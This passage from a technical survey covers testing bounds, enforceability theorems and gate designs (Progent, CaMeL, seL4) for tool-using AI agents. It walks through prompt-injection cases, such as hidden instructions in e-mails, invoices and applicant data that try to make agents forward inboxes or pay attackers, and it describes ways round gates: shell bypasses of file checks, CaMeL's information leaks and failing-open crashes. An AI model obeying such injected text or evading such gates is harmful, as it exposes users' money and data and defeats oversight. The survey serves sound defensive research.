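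The translation has two steps. Agarwal and colleagues first show that a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running summary, can compute attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens. They then build a table of that network's outputs on short strings and extract an automaton from it. The quantity bounded is the difference between the automaton's probabilities and those of a target distribution, summed over all strings. It is at most

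$\epsilon + \gamma + 2\delta$

where $\epsilon$ is the recurrent network's own error, $\gamma$ is the error the automaton adds on strings up to a chosen length, and $\delta$ is the probability of longer strings.

So far this is theory about a one-layer transformer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not run it on a real model. The table has a row and a column for every string up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, it has about 22 billion rows and $5 \times 10^{20}$ entries.

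They also give a test that uses samples to decide whether an unknown model's distribution is within some distance of a known automaton's. As stated, the test accepts at any distance below the threshold and rejects at any distance above it. No finite sample can do that for distributions just either side of the threshold, so a working version would need separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting, with a gap between them.

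### What clean tests are worth

Ordinary testing avoids most of this machinery. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

The 3 in $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure gives a bound of 1 percent, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such trials. One failure would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives about $3.7/n$ when there are no failures. About a dozen replies without a failure would give their 26 percent limit for Phi-4.

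A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day. A weaker bound may be enough if a gate also has to fail before any harm occurs.

Someone also has to check whether each reply is a failure. At one minute per reply, checking three million would take 50,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for about 25 people. An automatic judge is cheaper, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to $6/n$.

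The trials must also come from real use, because three million failure-free answers to benchmark questions bound the failure rate only on benchmark questions. Three million messages from a few thousand long conversations give a weaker bound than the formula suggests, because messages in the same conversation are not independent.

### How the inference comes undone

A test result, like a proof, is no longer valid once the developer updates the model, unless someone can argue separately that the update made nothing worse. Changing the model's settings can also affect the result. When Wadhwa and colleagues made Qwen3-4B always choose the most likely token instead of sampling, the number of risky code prompts fell from 103 to 85. The original certificate gave no grounds to expect this improvement.

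Changes in how a model is used can make a certificate even less reliable. If someone tested Qwen2-VL's right turns only in clear weather, they would have a valid interval for its failure rate in clear weather, but that interval would not apply to hard rain.

Adversaries are harder still, because they look for failures. Suppose that one request in a billion triggers a failure in ordinary use. Three million random trials have only a 0.3 percent chance of including such a request, but an attacker who discovers one can send it every time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put this as a lower bound on the expected loss per use of a model whose outputs pass through a guard:

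$\text{expected loss} \ge \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of uses that come from an adversary, $\sigma$ is the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the least harm such an output does. The formula does not include the guard's average error in ordinary use. If one use in 100,000 is an attack and half of the attacks succeed, there are five harmful outputs per million uses, regardless of the test results. Testers can include attacks in the population they sample, as the Lumos and BEAVER experiments do, but the certificate then covers only those attacks, not ones invented later.

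### Is verification impossible in principle?

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that the limits of verification would remain even with unlimited computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy together as one string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the claim that the output complies. A verifier, in this setting, is a formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. The theorem is that, for any such system and any sufficiently large $n$, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

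$P(x)\ \text{and}\ K(x) > n$

for any string $x$. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. A program could then list proofs until it found one for a given $n$, and print the $x$ that the statement names. That program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the digits of $n$, so its length is a constant plus roughly $\log n$. But it prints $x$, so $K(x)$ can be no greater than that length, which is less than $n$ once $n$ is large. The system would have proved something false.

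This reasoning is sound and closely follows a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. But the obstacle is the second half of the statement, because a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular string has very high complexity, whether or not the string describes compliant behaviour. Hasan's corollary makes the much stronger claim that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above a given complexity. That does not follow, and it is false for many policies.

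A payment order with a million random characters in its reference field has very high complexity, yet a program can check that the transfer does not exceed 1,000 euros by reading one number. More generally, if some program can decide whether any given instance complies with a rule, a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every case of compliance by writing out that program's steps, without proving anything about complexity.

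Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. The corollary would rule out this approach too, since a proof that a fixed system accepts is still a proof within that system.

Amer and colleagues prove that, if a model can output any finite string, an error-free guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program gives the right verdict on every string. Whether a piece of code will ever perform a harmful action, for example, is undecidable in general. However, real models have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite and an error-free guard exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it. The result also sets no minimum on average error, so an imperfect guard may still be right almost all the time in ordinary use. Both theorems assume a precisely defined policy, and nobody has written one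 for harmful advice.

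## Which rules can a gate enforce exactly?

A gate needs a precisely stated rule too, and rules about actions are often easy to state that way. The payment assistant's daily cap, for example, can be written in one line. A gate can't exactly enforce every precise rule, though, because it has to decide on each action without information about what will come next.

### Monitors that watch and stop

The basic result comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and operating system access checks are monitors of this kind. Such a monitor can base its decision on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what the program will do later or would have done with different inputs.

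A rule therefore has to meet three conditions before such a monitor can enforce it. First, whether a run of the program complies must depend on that run alone. Second, a run that has broken the rule must remain in violation however it continues, because the monitor cannot rely on a later step to correct it. Third, every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

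One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file. Once the bit is on, the monitor terminates the program at its first attempt to send. No monitor of this kind can exactly enforce the rule that messages reveal nothing about the file. A message reveals something if the program would have sent a different one had the file been different, and a single run does not show that.

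A gate cannot enforce some safety properties either. "No user waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property because a breach is clear as soon as ten seconds have passed. But a monitor cannot prevent that breach because, as Schneider points out, it cannot stop time from passing. Other researchers narrowed the class to safety properties whose breaches a computer can always detect, but Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that even this narrower class includes properties a monitor cannot enforce.

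*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can ban logins for three minutes after a system failure, because it only has to block logins. It cannot ensure that the system answers every request within three minutes, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin and colleagues proved that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold: the action that completes a violation is always one the monitor can prevent, a program can decide whether any given history still complies or could come to comply, and a system that has done nothing yet is compliant.

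### Monitors that hold actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) defined monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of their own, as well as stop the program. Such a monitor can hold an action back, act as if it had gone through, and release it once later actions have made the whole sequence acceptable. Databases treat transactions in much the same way.

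As a test case, Ray uses the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. This is not a safety property, and neither is the rule that the assistant eventually answers every e-mail. An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by holding each payment until a confirmation arrives and then releasing both, so an unconfirmed payment is never sent.

The same three researchers generalised this in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They proved that holding back actions works for what they call renewal properties, provided that a program can check whether any finite sequence complies and that doing nothing complies. An endless sequence obeys a renewal property exactly when it fully complies at infinitely many points. A series of payments fully complies whenever a confirmation has settled everything outstanding.

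The method fails if each payment needs its own confirmation and the payments overlap. If the assistant always starts a new payment before the previous one is confirmed, there is always an unconfirmed payment. An automaton that preserves the order of actions would then hold everything back forever, even if every confirmation arrived. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about programs that acquire and release resources.

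Holding back an action also works only if nothing depends on its result yet. A monitor cannot hold back an e-mail until the reply arrives, because there will be no reply until the e-mail is sent. Agents often run into this problem because they choose their next step based on what the last tool call returned.

### The theorem for irreversible actions

Ray's 2026 theorem covers gates that must decide immediately about irreversible actions. These actions can carry unlimited data, such as any recipient and any amount, so no finite list of forbidden actions can cover them all, and the gate has to store values. Ray gives it a fixed number of slots for values such as the logged-in user's name, and counters for each recipient that start at zero.

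Exact enforcement means that the gate is both sound and transparent: the executed actions obey the policy whatever the model proposes, and the gate changes nothing in a sequence that already complies. Call a history permitted if at least one continuation of it obeys the policy, and suppose that the gate can reliably look up certain facts, such as whether a recipient is on a list. The theorem then says:

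*A gate with a given type of memory can exactly enforce a non-empty policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and that type of memory is enough to recognise the permitted histories.*

A policy is non-empty if at least one sequence of actions obeys it.

To prove the "if" part, we build a gate that tracks the executed history and allows a proposed action exactly when adding it would leave that history permitted. The executed history is permitted at the start and remains so. For a safety property, that is enough to obey the policy, so the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because every prefix of a compliant sequence is a permitted history and so the gate never blocks any part of the sequence.

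For the "only if" part, suppose that a gate exactly enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of actions breaks the policy, even though it could still have turned out compliant at every finite point. If the model proposes that sequence, the actions up to each step leave a compliant continuation possible, so transparency requires the gate to allow every action. The gate therefore allows the whole sequence, which breaks the policy, so it is not sound.

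The gate's memory is also enough to recognise the permitted histories, because the gate has to allow every action in a history that could begin a compliant sequence and block the first action that makes compliance impossible.

Ray's proof has a gap. Its formal definition of soundness counts a breach only if it is certain after finitely many steps, and the infinite sequence in the argument contains no such breach. The proof works if soundness means that the whole executed sequence obeys the policy, as this report defines it.

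A gate that can replace a forbidden action with a permitted one may be more useful than one that only blocks, but Ray proves that it cannot enforce any additional policies. A gate that makes random decisions is also limited to safety properties if it must be sound with probability one.

The theorem is close to the 2012 result by Basin and colleagues. Ray's version adds the account of memory and lookups, and its gate lets the program continue after blocking an action instead of terminating it. Ray's version also assumes that blocking has no effect of its own. That is reasonable for sending an e-mail but not for steering a car, which keeps moving after the gate blocks a command.

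### Two rules about payments

Suppose the cap for one recipient is 100 euros a day, and the assistant proposes transfers of 60, 50 and 40 euros. The gate needs one running total:

| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 60 | Allow |
| 50 | 60 | 110 | Block |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | Allow |

The blocked transfer does not count towards the total, because no money moved. A monitor like Schneider's would have terminated the assistant at the second transfer. Ray's gate has to allow the third, because its decision depends only on executed actions and the new proposal, and 60 followed by 40 is a permitted history. Freezing the account after a blocked attempt would be a different rule, and to enforce it the gate would have to record blocked attempts as well as executed actions.

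A gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule exactly. When the assistant proposes a payment, a transparent gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow and make the sequence compliant. If no confirmation follows, the money has already gone and the executed sequence breaks the rule. Blocking the payment would prevent this, but it would also stop payments that were about to receive a confirmation.

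Developers can sometimes solve the problem by changing the actions. If the payment service can reserve money and release it later, they can forbid the assistant from releasing money before a confirmation arrives. This rule is a safety property, and the gate needs only one bit of memory per payment to enforce it. The approach does not work if the confirmation is the recipient's receipt for the money.

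### Checking the rules themselves

Anyone who writes a long set of rules will want software to check that the rules can block at least one action, since a set that can't is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can do this check for every rule set if the rule language is rich enough. A language with two counters is rich enough if its rules can raise them, lower them and test whether they are zero.

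The proof uses a two-counter machine, a simple imaginary computer. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or subtracts one from it. If the counter is already zero, a subtract instruction makes the machine jump to a different instruction instead. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they halt.

Ray turns the machine's program into a rule set about an action called "tick". Each tick carries out one instruction on the rule set's memory, and the rules forbid the tick that would reach the halt instruction. The rule set therefore forbids something exactly when the program halts, so a checker that worked on every rule set would also solve the halting problem.

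A gate could still enforce this rule set easily, because it only has to carry out one instruction per action. Enforcement doesn't require working out whether the gate will ever block anything. That question is decidable in principle for real counters, because they have a maximum value, but two 64-bit counters have $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible pairs of values, which is far too many to try.

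Ray also describes a restricted language in which a program can always answer the question. Rules can compare identities, for example to check that the person requesting a file is the one who logged in. They can also keep counters for each recipient and a fixed number of overall counters. These counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. The language can express spending caps, rate limits, overall quotas and the rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. Daily caps do not require resetting a counter, because each combination of recipient and day gets a new one.

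Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, a total that has passed a cap of 100 can never come back down, so the checker can treat all totals above 100 as one case, which leaves 102 cases (the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and "over 100"). Second, recipients do not affect each other's totals, so if any sequence of transfers can break the cap, a sequence involving a single recipient can too. The checker therefore needs to examine only one recipient, however many the assistant may pay. The problem is then in PSPACE, so the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the running time may grow exponentially.

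A rule that total refunds must not exceed total sales falls outside this language because it compares two counters. A gate could enforce it with one subtraction, but allowing such comparisons in general would bring back the original problem, because the difference between two rising counters can act as a counter that goes down.

Determining whether a rule is enforceable can also be hard. Basin and colleagues showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete for rules written as finite-state automata and undecidable for pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack of memory. For a temporal logic with time limits, it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially.

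### A practical test

These results give a developer three questions to ask about a rule: whether the event is visible before it happens, whether the rule is determinate (the same facts always give the same answer), and whether the gate has those facts when it must decide. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) uses similar criteria to decide which organisational requirements belong in a gate, and also considers whether people can tolerate the interruption and whether a later review would come too late. Koch offers these criteria as heuristics and has not tested them on deployed agents.

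The rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these ways may be buried deep in the program. Hamlen and colleagues note that more computing power does not help if the monitor never observes the event.

The gate must also be able to control the events it sees. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) labels each event by whether an enforcer can observe, suppress or cause it. The ability to cause events, which Ray's gate lacks, can make deadlines enforceable. If the law requires a company to erase a customer's data within a certain time, an enforcer with access to the database can erase the data before the deadline.

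Koch illustrates determinacy with an agent that buys supplies for a company. "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" and "purchases above 5,000 euros require human approval" both suit a gate well. "Supplier ranking should remain fair, explainable, and contestable" does not, and Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review. Even a determinate rule may fail to capture what its source meant. Hublet and colleagues' tool can identify many enforceable rules automatically, but they leave legal experts to judge whether a rule is an acceptable reading of the law. Their preliminary case study, which translated parts of the EU's data protection regulation, did not involve legal experts.

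The facts a rule depends on must also be available when the gate decides. The gate can look up a vendor on the approved list before the order goes out, but it could not enforce a ban on vendors who later turn out to be fraudulent, because nobody has that information at the time of purchase.

When a rule fails the test, a stricter rule may pass it. The assistant's personal-data rule fails because it depends on what a text means. A gate can enforce it without checking the content by blocking every e-mail to people outside the approved list. This gate is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks harmless e-mails to those people. Letting the harmless ones through requires a judge, and any guarantee then becomes statistical.

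## How are gates built around agents that use tools?

A gate can enforce a rule exactly only if it receives every proposed action and the agent cannot alter the gate. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how to build a component with these properties for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run any program. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an e-mail poses much the same threat, because it holds valid credentials and can request any of its tools.

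### The reference monitor

Anderson's solution is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the current user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the requirements themselves.
- It is tamper-proof. Otherwise an attacker can simply change the check.
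- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case.

One computer that failed this test was a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended that check while the operating system worked on the program's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson also warned against relying on teams hired to break into systems. Every known team had succeeded, but a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

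A gate for an agent can meet the second requirement by running as a separate program. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a gate that is the only connection between the model and its tools. The agent cannot edit ARM's rules, and developers can test each of its four layers of checks separately. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) evaluates agent defences against Anderson's requirements and concludes that only those outside the model can be both tamper-proof and impossible to bypass.

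The first requirement is harder to meet. *Ring-0 by Default* found that three command-line agents checked file paths in one tool but not another, so an agent could complete a forbidden write through the shell after the file tool had refused it. *Governed MCP* (2026) first claimed that a gate built into an operating system covered all of 123 paths from agent to system, but withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which the gate covered 43. The gate covered every tool call, but six system-call paths remained open.

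*Stop Means Stop* (2026) proves properties of a gate on the assumption that every effect goes through it, then tries to make that assumption true. Scanning the code for direct tool calls catches some accidental bypasses but misses calls that the code constructs while running. Running the tool without its own outside network connection is a stronger method, because any attempt to connect without going through the gate fails.

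### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the payment assistant has already sent a recipient 600 euros today, under a cap of 1,000, and now wants to send 300 more.

1. **Proposal.** The model writes a request that names the transfer tool, the recipient and the amount. The surrounding software turns this text into a structured call. No money has moved yet.
2. **Lookup.** The gate retrieves today's total for the recipient and checks whether the user has revoked access. It takes these facts from its own records, because the model's account of them could be wrong.
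3. **Decision.** The new total would be 900 euros, so the gate allows the call.
4. **Execution.** The gate passes the call to the payment service, using credentials that the model never receives. If it had blocked the call, it would have returned an error, and the model could have tried something else.
5. **Record.** The gate updates the total and logs the call. In ARM's log, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone checking the log can detect a later change.

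*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reduces such a gate to two functions. One takes the gate's current state, the tool and its arguments, and returns a response and a new state. The other updates the state after other events, and can, for example, withdraw the e-mail tool once the agent has read text from an untrusted source.

The order of the last two steps matters because if the gate crashes after sending the money but before updating the total, the next transfer may exceed the cap. A safer gate reserves the 300 euros in its records before sending the payment and releases them if the payment fails.

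### Permissions and sandboxes

The simplest designs have the operating system enforce the rules. A sandbox confines the agent to certain files, programs and network connections. The trusted base is the list of permissions and the system that enforces it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses seL4, an operating-system kernel small enough that researchers have proved it correct. The agent runs in an isolated compartment and reaches each tool through a separate channel.

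The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers hide instructions in the data it reads, an attack called prompt injection. With every tool available, attacks succeeded in 48 percent of cases on seL4 and 52 percent without it. Isolation alone helps little, because an agent allowed to call the transfer tool can still send money to an attacker. Removing tools that a task does not need would help, but a payment task needs the transfer tool.

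A gate can also sit below the tools and check the requests that programs make to the operating system (system calls) or network. *Kairos* (2026) does this to catch effects that the agent never declares as tool calls. But a request to send bytes over a connection is less informative than a tool call such as "transfer 300 euros to this account". *AgentBouncer* (2026) uses a language model to decide on system calls that its prepared list does not cover, so that part of the gate is a judge.

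### Rule languages

A rule language lets developers write the policy in terms of the agent's own actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a check and an enforcement step. For example, when the agent tries to transfer money, one rule checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, requires the user's confirmation. The software connects to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and can apply rules before an action, after its result comes back and when the agent finishes.

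The trusted base includes this connection and the code behind each check, such as the list of family members. An enforcement can stop the agent, prompt the user or carry out a fixed action. It can also prompt the model to reconsider, but then the model makes the decision, so a rule that relies on this provides no guarantee.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous instruction in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out 79 percent of the hazardous instructions in the worst category. The rules also lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 59 to 54 percent. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the results show that the language can express the rules and that the software applies them. The results don't show how many unforeseen hazards a developer's rules would catch. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote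 the robot's rules from a few examples, they caught 71 percent of the hazards.

AgentSpec allows an action if no rule applies to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks any tool call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The rules cover tool names and arguments, so a policy can allow Slack messages to only one person.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the task proceeds. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

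$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$

or in words: only if it allows nothing new. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied, makes this comparison. Any other change needs approval.

In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. The first policy allows only a search for that e-mail. One item on the list is to send a summary of recent e-mails over Slack, so the policy has to expand, which requires approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy automatically narrows to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send e-mail, so the gate blocks the call. Even if the attack causes the policy-writing model to propose a new rule, the solver flags the proposal as an expansion.

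Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3 to 3.9 percent, with little change in task success. But these tests automatically approved every expansion, which disabled the solver's protection, so the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o writes policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

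The solver's guarantee does not ensure that the initial policy is correct. Progent also cannot stop attacks that use only the tool calls the task needs. For example, an attacker can persuade a shopping agent to prefer one valid product over another without breaking any rule.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted text can influence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A second, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, such as e-mails, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which sources each value came from, and can check a policy before every tool call.

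Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The planner writes a program that opens the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and makes one transfer. An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a second transfer, because the planner never reads the invoice. The instruction can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's account number. Preventing this requires a policy such as "the account number must come from the user's saved contacts", which the interpreter can enforce because it tracks where the number came from. The trusted base is the interpreter, the source labels and the policies. The policies hold even if the planner is unreliable, but the plan must come only from trusted text.

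Published results show that these gates provide strong security but reduce task completion by varying amounts. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that, in a run on all of AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. With Progent, the agent completed 59 of those tasks, but at least 20 attacks succeeded.

*MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's protection in the paper's own runs came from agents not finishing their work, since an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. In 5,581 cases both the attack and the user's task failed, and in 4,706 of these the agent had made at most two tool calls. Often the model, MiniMax-M2.7, had not produced the kind of program or tool call that CaMeL expects, so better models may fail fewer of the user's tasks.

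Many evaluations of CaMeL leave its policies off, so they test only whether untrusted text can add actions to the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halves CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

They also found two leaks in the way CaMeL tracks values. In a simplified example of the first, a program sets a variable called `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when an assignment that depends on a secret actually runs. If the balance is high, the assignment never runs, so `rich` stays true and unmarked. The program can then send an e-mail if `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high. The second leak occurs because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts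 can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved that its tracking is sound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their agent matched the task success of CaMeL run without policies on the banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Fixing the plan in advance is particularly hard when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice. The plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it. The plan already included that click, and a rule about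 clicks can't easily block the advertisement while allowing a real notice.

### Several agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL's protection can disappear when one protected agent gives work to another. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetches the applicant data, which contains a hidden instruction to e-mail everything to an outside address. The coordinator's planner never reads this text, but its program pastes the summary into a request to a third agent that sends messages. That agent treats the request as its user's, so its planner reads the hidden instruction and adds a step that sends the e-mail.

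Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool's output, and data keeps its source labels when it moves to another agent.

In tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points compared with unprotected agents, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, separate CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

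Multi-CaMeL inherits the first of the two tracking leaks, so a program could in principle slip untrusted data into an instruction. The tests also ran with the policies turned off and covered only agents arranged in a hierarchy.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its result is not evidence of whether the gate works. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's sequence of actions, which simulates a fully compromised model. This is a better test of gating, because a gate has to work whatever the model proposes.

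### Gates that improve task success

These defences usually reduce task success somewhat, but Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a case where gates raised it in *Reason Less, Verify More*. They used the airline section of τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and report success without any error message. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78 percent of observed failures left the database wrong even though no tool returned an error.

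Reddy and colleagues added four gates that read the database but never change it. They block ineligible cancellations, incorrect baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not read first. When a gate blocks a call, it returns a reason to the agent.

Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. The share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. A replication with new random seeds and 15 attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent.

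Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 percent, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. With the gates, the agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs across several set-ups, while without them it did so in at most one run in 16 in any set-up. In another task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which never succeeded.

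With the gates, GPT-5.2's success rate also rose, from 61.2 to 71.6 percent. This is weaker evidence, because Reddy and colleagues did not replicate it and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But even this stronger model proposed changes that the gates blocked in 43 of its 250 attempts.

Gates added little in two other tests. The benchmark's retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, and success there was 62.5 percent without gates and 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests. On BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark, the gate never blocked anything.

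Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate's blocks against the benchmark's reference solutions. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they had left out of the main test:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
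| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The baggage gate gives the same answer every time, but it is usually wrong because its code misstates the airline's rule. Precision also doesn't measure how many violations a gate misses. The audit counts a block as correct if the reference solution avoids the blocked change, even though the policy may not forbid that change.

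Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal reduced success, but the two-point drop was small compared with the uncertainty in the main result. They wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, and did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Some of the gain may have come from the reasons the gates gave the agent.

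### When the gate itself fails

If one of these airline gates crashes, the system lets the proposed call through, which is called failing open. Reddy and colleagues chose this design so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate work, which is reasonable in an experiment about task success. But it means the guarantee that no forbidden cancellation takes effect holds only while the gate is working. An attacker who finds an input that crashes the gate, such as a date in an unexpected format, can get a forbidden call through.

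A gate that fails closed blocks calls when it crashes. This keeps it sound, but the agent can do nothing until someone repairs the gate. *Governed MCP* takes this approach and tests whether the gate blocks calls when it fails. Failing closed is usually better for payments, because a delayed transfer is easier to fix than a stolen one.

Progent blocks calls that no rule covers, but a developer who installs it still has to decide whether it should also fail closed, meaning that it blocks calls when the checking program crashes or takes too long to answer.

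### State that changes after the check

A correct decision can also become wrong before the action takes effect. Suppose a recipient has received 600 euros today and the assistant proposes two transfers of 300 euros at the same moment. If the gate checks each transfer against the total of 600, it approves both because 900 is within the cap, and the recipient ends up with 1,200. The gate can prevent this by locking the total while it checks and updates it, so that it checks the second transfer against 900.

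A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when something can change between a check and the action that relies on it. For example, an agent might read a file, plan its next step, and then act on what it read after someone has changed the file. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025) proposes rewriting the prompt, monitoring for risky sequences of calls, and merging the check and the action into a single tool. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, these three remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 percent on a benchmark of 66 tasks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the flaw in web browsing, where a page can change after the agent looks at it but before it clicks, so the same click can have a different effect.

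Locking works only for records that the gate controls. *Kairos* instead holds an action's effects in a staging area and checks them just before releasing them, when more information is available. If the gate blocks a held effect, it must notify the agent, or the agent will continue as if the action had happened.

### Approvals for one exact action

Human approval has the same weakness. A manager might approve a 900-euro payment to a supplier, and the agent might then change the account number. If the system recorded only that the manager approved "the supplier payment", the changed payment goes through.

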